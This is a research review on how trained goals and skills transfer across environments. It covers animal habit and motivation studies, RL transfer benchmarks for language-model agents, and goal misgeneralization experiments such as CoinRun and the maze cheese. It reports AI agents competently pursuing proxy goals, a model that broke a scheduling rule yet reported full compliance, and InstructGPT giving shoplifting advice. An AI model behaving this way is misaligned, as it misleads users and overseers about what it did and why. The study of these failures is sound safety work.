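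With more training, an action that began as a way to get food can become a habit. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed a lever less after the food was devalued if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but not if they had earned 500. Yuki Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that long training did not have this effect when rats could choose between two actions that earned different foods. Variety in the training apparently kept the rats' actions dependent on the value of the food. Researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of long training in people, however. Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts in 2018.

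If an animal carries on after an outcome is devalued, it isn't acting for the sake of that outcome at its present value. It may be acting out of habit or pursuing another goal it has acquired, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

### When training changes the goal

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that people can acquire new goals when an activity that began as a means becomes an end. For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he grows rich. A craftsman may keep doing careful work when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it. Allport called such motives *functionally autonomous* because they no longer depend on the needs that produced them.

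In a devaluation test, the rich sailor would look like a rat acting out of habit, because he keeps sailing even though his wages have become worthless to him. Blocking his usual way of sailing would distinguish the two. If his ship is sold, he buys a boat or moves to the coast, which a habit triggered by the old ship would not make him do. Allport's argument rests largely on everyday examples like this, which make it plausible that means become ends but don't show how often it happens or which kinds of training cause it.

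Rewards may also work in the opposite direction and turn something people did for its own sake into a means to an end. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing. Others received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom and offered no certificates. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised.

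The surprised children received the same certificate, so receiving a reward can't account for the difference. Lepper and his colleagues argued that children who expect a reward come to see it as their reason for drawing, and lose that reason when the reward stops. Behaviourists disputed how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about a hundred experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce interest, except when people expect a tangible reward simply for taking part. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity by about a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it by about as much. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko answered in 2001 that the loss occurs on tasks people already enjoy,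 and that rewards can raise interest in dull ones.

Both camps find that an expected, tangible reward for taking part in an enjoyable activity tends to make people do less of it afterwards. They disagree about how much this matters in schools and workplaces, where many tasks are dull and rewards often depend on doing well. The shared finding matters for the transfer of goals because a reward can increase a behaviour during training and still weaken the motive that would have sustained it elsewhere.

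### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

People's values carry over weakly from one situation to another, and what carries over depends partly on why the person acted in the first situation. We can't safely assume the same of an AI agent trained on many environments.

People bring motives to their training. The nursery-school children liked drawing before anyone offered them a certificate, and parents and friends had been shaping the values of the pupils in the 84 schools for years. The training was short by comparison. The children in the drawing experiment drew for a few minutes, whereas reinforcement learning can put an agent through an enormous number of attempts. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned to imitate the writing of people with all sorts of motives, but studies of people can't show how easily reinforcement learning changes what the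 model has learned. It might instil the intended values far more thoroughly than any school could, or it might instil a proxy goal just as thoroughly.

The deceit studies also measured differences between children, while developers need to know how often a particular agent behaves as intended. If every child had been honest on every test, honesty would have carried over perfectly, but there would have been no differences to correlate. The correlation of 0.20 therefore doesn't predict how often an honest agent will become dishonest in a new environment. Developers can measure how often an agent behaves as intended by running it thousands of times from the same starting point.

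Outcome devaluation is also hard to apply to AI agents. An agent usually receives no reward once its training has ended, so its behaviour can stay the same when the reward disappears, whether or not it was ever aiming at reward. A developer could instead tell a language model that the result it is working towards has become useless, and see whether it stops. That would test whether the model understands the purpose of its task, but a model that wanted only a good rating might stop just as quickly if it expected the developer to approve.

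## Does training on many environments make AI agents more capable in new ones?

Varied practice helps people use a skill in a wider range of conditions, and developers hope that varied environments will do the same for AI agents. For a long time they had little evidence either way, because researchers usually tested a game-playing agent on the same levels it had trained on.

### From generated levels to generalist agents

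In December 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program, so agents can always be tested on new ones. Agents trained on a few hundred levels of a game did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and in some games they needed about 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Each agent learned a single game, so this was near transfer, to new levels of the same game. Researchers later used one of these games for the coin experiment.

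DeepMind's XLand, from July 2021, varied the game as well as the level. Software generated three-dimensional worlds and the games to play in them, and agents practised about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Without further training, they earned some reward on almost all held-out tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Each agent received a description of its current goal along with what it saw, so it didn't have to work out the goal from rewards alone. In January 2023 DeepMind introduced AdA, an "adaptive agent" trained in a larger version of XLand. AdA got several attempts at an unfamiliar task and improved within minutes, about as quickly as people did. It did this by remembering its earlier attempts, while its network stayed fixed. This is close to what Bransford and Schwartz call preparation for future learning.

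DeepMind's Gato (May 2022) was a single network that learned by imitating recordings of 604 tasks, such as playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of them. It needed new demonstrations to learn tasks outside this set. Its earlier training helped with some of these tasks, but not with the Atari game Boxing.

DeepMind's SIMA, from March 2024, follows typed instructions in commercial video games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. DeepMind trained versions of it on all but one of the games. On average, they did nearly as well on the game they hadn't trained on as agents trained on that game alone. SIMA 2, from November 2025, is built around the language model Gemini and can carry out instructions in several games it never trained on.

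Much of the research has since moved to language models that use tools. These models have already learned a great deal from text, so an environment that is new to their RL training may still resemble something in that text.

### Training on one environment and testing on another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between five text-based environments. The agent shops in a simulated online store in WebShop, answers questions using a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid to find objects in BabyAI. They trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters, and averaged the results of eight attempts at each test task.

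Skills transferred very well from easy to hard tasks within an environment. The team classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the 7B model succeeded at them before this training. Training it on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100.

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The first row of the table gives the untrained 7B model's scores, and the other rows give how many points each kind of training added or took away.

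| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment (score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

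Training in one environment raised the 7B model's score there by an average of 41 points, and its scores in the other four by an average of 3.4. The 3B model gained 51 points in the training environment and 3.3 in the others. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in unseen environments rose and 12 fell.

The 7B model's largest gain in an unseen environment came from training on SearchQA, which raised its WebShop score by 18.48 points. A plausible explanation is that both environments require searching. In one run the team examined, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details and picked the right item.

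The largest loss came after training on BabyAI, when the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step, and couldn't choose valid actions without one. But TextCraft and ALFWorld don't provide a list either, and the same agent improved slightly in both. The 3B model's WebShop score also rose after BabyAI training, from 15.30 to 28.36. Dependence on the list may explain part of the 7B model's loss, but it can't explain all of it.

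The team also trained the 7B model on one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. It usually learned the second without forgetting the first. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly better than one trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Training on BabyAI hurt performance in these runs too. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.30 on WebShop, but only 23.00 after further training on BabyAI.

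Training on all five environments in succession gave about the same final scores as training on a random mixture of them, so one agent can learn several environments at once. Neither experiment could test transfer, because both used every environment for training. The runs with two environments allow a rough comparison. Averaged over the 20 orders, the agent gained 3.8 points in the three environments it had never seen, hardly more than the 3.4 it gained from training on one. Two environments may be too few to make a difference.

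### When practice makes agents worse elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training on one environment usually reduces success in others. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the team first trained it to imitate expert solutions. They then trained separate copies of the model, each on one environment. The table gives success rates in per cent, and a plus sign marks the gain in the environment each copy trained on.

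| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | +28.7 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| WebShop, with irrelevant detail | 25.8 | +27.7 | 11.8 | 15.5 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | +35.7 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | +20.2 |

With ordinary training, all 12 success rates in unseen environments fell. For a second starting model, which had received a little WebShop training and no imitation training, success rates fell in four of six cases.

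The two studies got opposite results even for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores for both models that Xi and colleagues tested, but lowered them for both starting models in the other study. Those starting models had already been trained on WebShop, so their scores may have had further to fall.

Some training environments did less harm than others. Liu and colleagues ranked them by how well agents trained on each one did in the rest, and SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. SciWorld and Sokoban both describe each situation in roughly 3,000 characters and require long plans. WebShop's descriptions are just as long, but its tasks need less planning, and ALFWorld's descriptions average only 1,572 characters. Realism didn't predict the ranking, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld, which came last, simulates realistic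 household chores. Obvious similarity between environments didn't predict transfer either. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet training on ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld more than training on Sokoban or WebShop did.

A ranking of four environments is weak evidence for a general rule. The ranking could also reflect how much each agent had learned, since the SciWorld agent improved least in its own environment and may have changed least overall. The team therefore trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long. This raised its gain in Sokoban to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent gained in ALFWorld, but the Sokoban agent still did better in unseen environments.

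An experiment gives better evidence about the length of the descriptions. During training, the team added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, to about half of the attempts, without changing the tasks or rewards. This improved 11 of 15 success rates in unseen environments. The variation may have taught the agent what to ignore. But 14 of the 15 rates were still below the starting model's, so the added details mostly reduced the damage caused by training.

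Writing out their reasoning also helped agents perform in a new environment. An agent trained on ALFWorld without reasoning step by step before acting had a success rate of 1.0% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% for an agent that reasoned. In ALFWorld itself the two differed by only about nine points, so testing them only there would have greatly underestimated the difference.

### More environments

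Neither team trained on more than five environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that generates hundreds of them, each a small program with a database and a set of tools. Training on 10 of these environments severely reduced agents' performance on outside tests of tool use. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. Agents trained on a few environments may learn to rely on quirks that stop being useful when training covers hundreds. That would explain why narrow training caused losses while other teams report gains.

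Two similar projects also found that adding environments helps, with diminishing returns. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that scores on an outside test improved as the number of environments grew from 50 to 85, with most of the improvement coming by 75.

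To find out what a developer should add, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately. They measured failure by the *loss* L, the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is zero when the agent always succeeds. As the amount D of one ingredient grows, the loss follows

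L = L∞ + K·D^(−α),

where L∞ is the loss that remains however much of the ingredient the developer adds, K is a constant, and a larger α means faster improvement. For an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, α was 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 24% of the avoidable loss (1 − 2^(−0.39)), doubling the tasks removes 15%, and doubling the attempts removes 7%. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that the team tried.

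He and colleagues then separated two ways environments can differ. A new *world* is, for instance, a different code repository or app. A new *structure* keeps the same world but changes the tools or the format of their output. New worlds helped more, with an α of 0.44 compared with 0.28 for new structures. Changing only the content, such as assigning a new bug to fix in the same repository, had an α of 0.07.

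These results are encouraging for developers, but the tests are closer to the training than the number of environments suggests. He and colleagues took agents trained on programming and tested them on more programming, in unfamiliar repositories. All the environments in *Agent World Model* offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, and one of the outside tests uses the same standard. A household robot game and an online shop have much less in common. Researchers also lack a good way to measure how varied a collection is, so a thousand generated environments may differ less than their number implies. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the evaluation of diversity as under-researched.

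### Richer environments and larger models

Training in one elaborate environment can also help. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in the simulated customer support department of a fictional computer parts company. The company's database holds more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Its success rate also rose on two outside tests, from 68.7% to 76.1% on one of retail customer service and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks that includes marking coursework and managing servers.

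The team credits the environment's quality, diversity and realism. It didn't train a comparison model in a simpler or less realistic version, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these properties. The researchers work for Surge AI, which makes the environment, so they have an interest in the result. Their emphasis on realism also conflicts with the ranking by Liu and colleagues.

Another experiment from the company is a better test of far transfer. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web searches and the like. None was a software engineering task, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also improved on four other outside tests.

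The team first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, then trained it with RL on the same tasks. They didn't measure the effect of each stage separately, and they ran the whole experiment only once. Second and third passes through the tasks made the model worse. The team takes this as a sign of overfitting and a reason to add new tasks instead of repeating old ones.

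Training on coding tasks also improves results on other coding tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that the same company trained on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved on all six outside tests, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain was on the smallest test, where the model went from completing 1 of 20 large projects to completing 5.

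Model size may partly explain why these results differ from the earlier losses. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that larger models gain more from RL, while small ones tend to learn strategies that don't work in unseen environments. But size can't be the whole explanation. The models in *EnvFactory* all improved as the number of environments grew, though they were about the same size (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) as those in the studies that found weak or negative transfer.

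### Which shared parts carry the gain?

Thorndike and Woodworth would expect an agent to improve more in a new environment the more elements that environment shares with the old one. The experiments suggest that these shared elements may include the interface, the way of searching, and the way of organising long tasks.

A shared interface probably helps skills transfer. The office tasks included work in a command-line terminal, which software engineers also use, and SIMA saw a screen and used a keyboard and mouse in every game. But a shared interface isn't necessary, since the trillion-parameter coding model improved on two tests where it reached its tools through software it had never used in training. An agent can also rely too heavily on its interface, as may have happened with BabyAI's list of valid actions.

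The evidence that search skills transfer is more direct. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to answer questions about a fictional world by searching for facts, then tested them in newly generated worlds that shared no facts with the first. The agents did about as well, and the better ones still made more searches when a question required more steps. They couldn't have relied on remembered facts, so they must have learned a way of searching that carried over. But search skills don't transfer from every environment. In one of Xi and colleagues' examples, an agent trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same query in SearchQA, while an agent trained on SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer.

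Work habits seem to have transferred in the office experiment. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, compared the same trained model with the original on 731 programming tasks. The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It added 112 lines of code on average, down from 416, and reread less of what it had already seen. Checking results and remembering what the user asked for are useful in both office work and programming. The team suggests that training made the model better at using programming knowledge it already had. If so, office practice worked like a hint in the radiation problem, which helped people use what they already knew rather than teaching them the solution.

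This explanation has the same weakness as Thorndike's theory, because shared elements are easy to find once the result is known. Experiments that change one element and keep the rest fixed, such as by adding irrelevant detail to descriptions, provide stronger evidence. Nobody has yet run such an experiment on checking one's work, for example by training two agents on the same office tasks and rewarding only one for verifying its results.

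### Success rates and goals

All of these experiments measure how often an agent succeeds. A success shows that the agent's behaviour met the requirements the test checked. A failure could be a capability failure or goal misgeneralization, and the success rate doesn't distinguish them. The BabyAI-trained agent's WebShop score may have collapsed because the agent couldn't operate the shop, or because it operated the shop well but bought something the shopper hadn't asked for.

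Xi and colleagues took a step towards separating these cases by having a language model sort failed attempts into eight types. One type is an action the environment can't interpret, which is a failure of skill. Another is sacrificing a shopper's main requirement to satisfy a minor one, which could be poor judgement or a different goal. The types describe what went wrong, but the team didn't design them to identify the agent's goal.

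The office experiment comes closest to measuring goals, if a goal means the task a user sets. In one test, the model had to plan a student's schedule using only second-year courses. The original model listed this rule, then broke it while fixing an overloaded semester and still reported that every course complied. The trained model followed the rule. Ritchie and colleagues found similar differences in programming, but they looked only at tasks where the original model had failed and the trained one had succeeded. Their examples can't show how often training makes an agent better or worse at keeping to its task.

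Standing values and final motives would need different tests. For example, to find out whether a customer support agent is trying to help customers or to please the grader, researchers would need a case where the grader overlooks something the customer needs.

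## How can an AI agent keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal?

To tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its skills, researchers need a test in which it can competently do something other than its task. Langosco and colleagues built several such tests from the Procgen games, posted the first results in 2021 and published them at a conference in 2022. These were the first demonstrations of trained agents competently pursuing the wrong goal, a failure that people worried about advanced AI had discussed since at least 2016.

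### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The agent sees only the picture on the screen. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels generated by a program. In every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the level ended when the agent touched the coin. The agents learned to reach it reliably.

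For the test, the team moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Because it sometimes hit the coin on the way, the team also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Agents missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found nearly identical scores whether the coin was visible or not.

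CoinRun can produce a capability failure too. In slides for the 2022 conference, Langosco and colleagues give an example in which changing the picture's contrast leaves the agent unable to play properly. When the coin was moved, the agent could still play, and the only change was that running right was no longer the same as getting the coin.

### Corners, colours and keys

The team's first maze experiment is stronger evidence than CoinRun that an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, because the CoinRun agent may have learned little more than to keep pressing "right". The agent in the maze is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner, but every maze was different, so the mouse had to find a new route each time. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and found its way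 to the corner.

In both games the proxy goal was a direction or a place, but the second maze experiment used two visible features. The agent trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the object whose colour matched its training and the one whose shape did. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines, and the training rewards were consistent with both.

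Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to examine whether such agents generally learn colours rather than shapes, as the 89% might suggest. They first found a flaw in the original pictures: the software shrinks the screen before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most of 100 newly trained agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

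Their proposed explanation is that the network receives the red, green and blue parts of a picture separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line mainly through the red part or mainly through the green part. Both work equally well in training but lead to different choices later. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red line and a green one explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, and the rest remains unexplained.

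The agents in each of these comparisons differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and the selection of training levels. The same training procedure can therefore produce equally skilled agents with different preferences. Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who tests one agent and then trains another with a new seed can't assume the test result still holds.

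In Keys and Chests, the last experiment of Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and keys were only a means to that end. Each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

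Picking up a key had never earned a reward. The agent behaved somewhat like Allport's retired sailor, who still goes to sea after he no longer needs the wages. During training, collecting keys was a good guide to what to do next. Unlike the position of the coin, though, this proxy was never a perfect substitute for the intended objective, because an agent that only collected keys would have scored nothing.

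### When a proxy goal can take over

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills. An agent that has practised on only a few levels may memorise a sequence of moves, and it will then fail at everything in a new level. Second, some proxy goal must correlate with the intended objective in training but not in the new setting.

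The first condition is a problem for developers because the variety that makes an agent competent in new environments also makes it possible for the agent to pursue the wrong goal there. The second condition is easy to meet, since complex environments contain many things that usually accompany success.

Even when both conditions hold, whether an agent learns the proxy depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training procedure to learn some patterns more easily than others. The team expects agents to be more likely to learn a proxy when it is simpler to recognise than the intended objective, or when it gives more frequent signs of progress, as keys do compared with chests. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

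Their formal definition requires a low reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that goal-pursuing agents explain the behaviour better than goalless devices. The only test it has passed was an easy one on a small grid, where it separated misdirected policies from lost ones. In that test, an "agent" took the best step towards a particular square, apart from some random moves, and a "device" only reacted to what was directly in front of it, such as a wall. The researchers scripted the paths to imitate the different kinds of failure, so the test confirms that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but doesn't show how well it would work on the behaviour of a trained network.

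### Two proxies in one agent

The networks in these experiments have two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next move. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training procedure uses these estimates to calculate whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. The two outputs may not reflect the same goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures from CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher when the agent was just to the left of the final wall, where the coin had been in training, than when it was elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, so the critic had also learned a proxy.

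The team then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An actor that aimed for the situations the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The result rules out one rival explanation of the original experiment, that the agent was heading for the wall. It also means that correcting the critic might not be enough, since the actor can learn a different proxy than the critic whose estimates trained it.

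### Shields, sums and shoplifting

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in other kinds of systems. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid with apples, monsters and shields. It gained one point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and each shield destroyed one monster on contact. The agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced the grid without monsters, and they switched to collecting apples once the monsters were gone.

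The rules were the same in this test as in training, but the agent's own success took it into a situation it hadn't encountered before. It also had evidence against the proxy during training, because apples had earned it points and shields never had. But preferring shields reduced its score so little in a short game that training didn't remove the preference.

Another case involved no reinforcement learning. The team gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. The prompt included an instruction to give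 the result once all the values were known, but Gopher behaved as if the rule were to ask at least one question before answering.

A third example shows how hard it can be to tell why a commercial model misbehaves. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had consisted mostly of innocent questions, the proxy goal "give an informative answer" would have earned just as much reward as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the scoring was at fault, and the model did what its training rewarded. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

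These cases require a wider definition than the reward-based one, and Shah and colleagues' definition covers any system that learns. They count a system as capable of the intended task if a better prompt or a little extra training would quickly get it to succeed. Gopher easily meets this test because it can add 6 and 2. An agent that lacked the skill for the intended task but competently did something else would count as a case under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but not under Shah and colleagues'.

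### The variety that was missing

The CoinRun agents had trained on levels with many different layouts, and this variety improved their skills as intended. It did not teach them to pursue the coin, because the coin was always in the same position. Another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have helped, since reaching the coin and reaching its usual position would still have earned the same reward.

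Langosco and colleagues tested this by training more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of the training levels were randomised, agents ran past the coin much less often, and more randomisation reduced this further. In the randomised levels, an agent that missed the coin earned nothing, however well it ran, so the reward distinguished the proxy from the intended objective.

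The result is encouraging because a few well-chosen levels did what a huge number of ordinary ones could not. But the agents had now practised on the same kind of level as the test. The result shows that designers can correct a proxy once they know which feature to vary, and in CoinRun they knew because they had created the problem. The replication by Shah and colleagues is a stronger test of transfer. They trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agents went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where they had never seen one.

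In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and increased the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. As the region grew, the agents got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Even in training, going to the corner was no longer enough to find the cheese, but it still helped because it brought the mouse close. Agents can evidently keep following a proxy despite some contrary evidence, as in the game with the shields. The amount of variety needed to remove a proxy seems to depend on how much reward the agent loses by following it.

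*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same failure in a new set of environments, grid worlds generated by computer. The agents were trained by *domain randomization*, the standard method of drawing training levels at random. They were less prone to the failure when the training procedure instead looked for levels where they scored far below the best possible score, an approach with some theoretical support.

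### Do these agents have goals at all?

Saying that a mouse in a maze has the wrong goal may attribute too much to it. Perhaps the network has only learned to respond to certain cues, such as open space to the right or a patch of yellow, and people watching it read a goal into its behavior. The agent in Keys and Chests partly supports this objection. It kept collecting keys that had become useless, much as a rat acting out of habit keeps pressing a lever for food that has lost its value.

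Both teams reply that their definitions concern behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't show that the network searches through possible plans for the one that best serves its objective. On this reading, "the mouse's goal is the corner" is shorthand for a prediction that the mouse will find a route there in mazes it has never seen. The reply is sound, but it leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to the goal.

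*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of one of the original maze networks. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The researchers then ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. It was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. The paper concludes that the network has several goals and that the circumstances determine which one it follows.

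They also found 11 groups of values inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese. In one test they replaced these values with values recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same position. They could also send the mouse to many, but not all, parts of the maze by changing a single value out of 32,768. Alex Turner, one of the researchers, later attracted the mouse to the top right corner by adding a set of numbers to the network's internal values.

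These interventions are evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the mouse reacts directly to the picture. The network has an internal marker for a destination, and moving it redirects the mouse's whole route. But the marker may only record where the cheese is, while another part of the network makes the mouse go there. The experiments also count against the simplest version of the opposite view, that the mouse pursues one wrong goal everywhere, since it goes for the corner in some mazes and the cheese in others.

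*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that reinforcement learning may never give an AI system a well-defined final goal, only competing rules of thumb that different contexts activate. It argues that training selects these rules because they are useful, so they could still include dangerous behaviour, such as gaining power over others. The argument is plausible, but it concerns much more powerful systems that didn't exist when the experiments were done, and the maze and CoinRun results don't test it. The experiments do suggest that competing rules would be harder to predict than a single wrong goal, because a researcher who has identified the rule an agent follows in one situation may know little about how it will act in the next.

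### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more order in such preferences than a patchwork might suggest. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, and the other 96 then trained on a second one. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, letting it choose between the two objects in each pair. Some had colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

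If an agent's choices are coherent, it should be possible to give each object a score s such that

P(the agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

An agent that usually preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would not fit this formula. Brown and Young estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right in 89.73% of cases. Training had not required this consistency, since the agents had only had one object to find. It could arise without deliberation, because a network with a weak pull toward red things and a strong pull toward crosses would produce the same pattern.

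Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the agent in the original maze experiment had followed colour. The networks and pictures were different, and the results were sensitive to the random seed, so there is little reason to expect a general rule about which feature has more influence.

The study's most important result for training on one environment after another is that agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second, even when those features were no longer part of the objective. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more strongly and learned the new feature less well. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would tend to value rings less than if its first goal had not been red.

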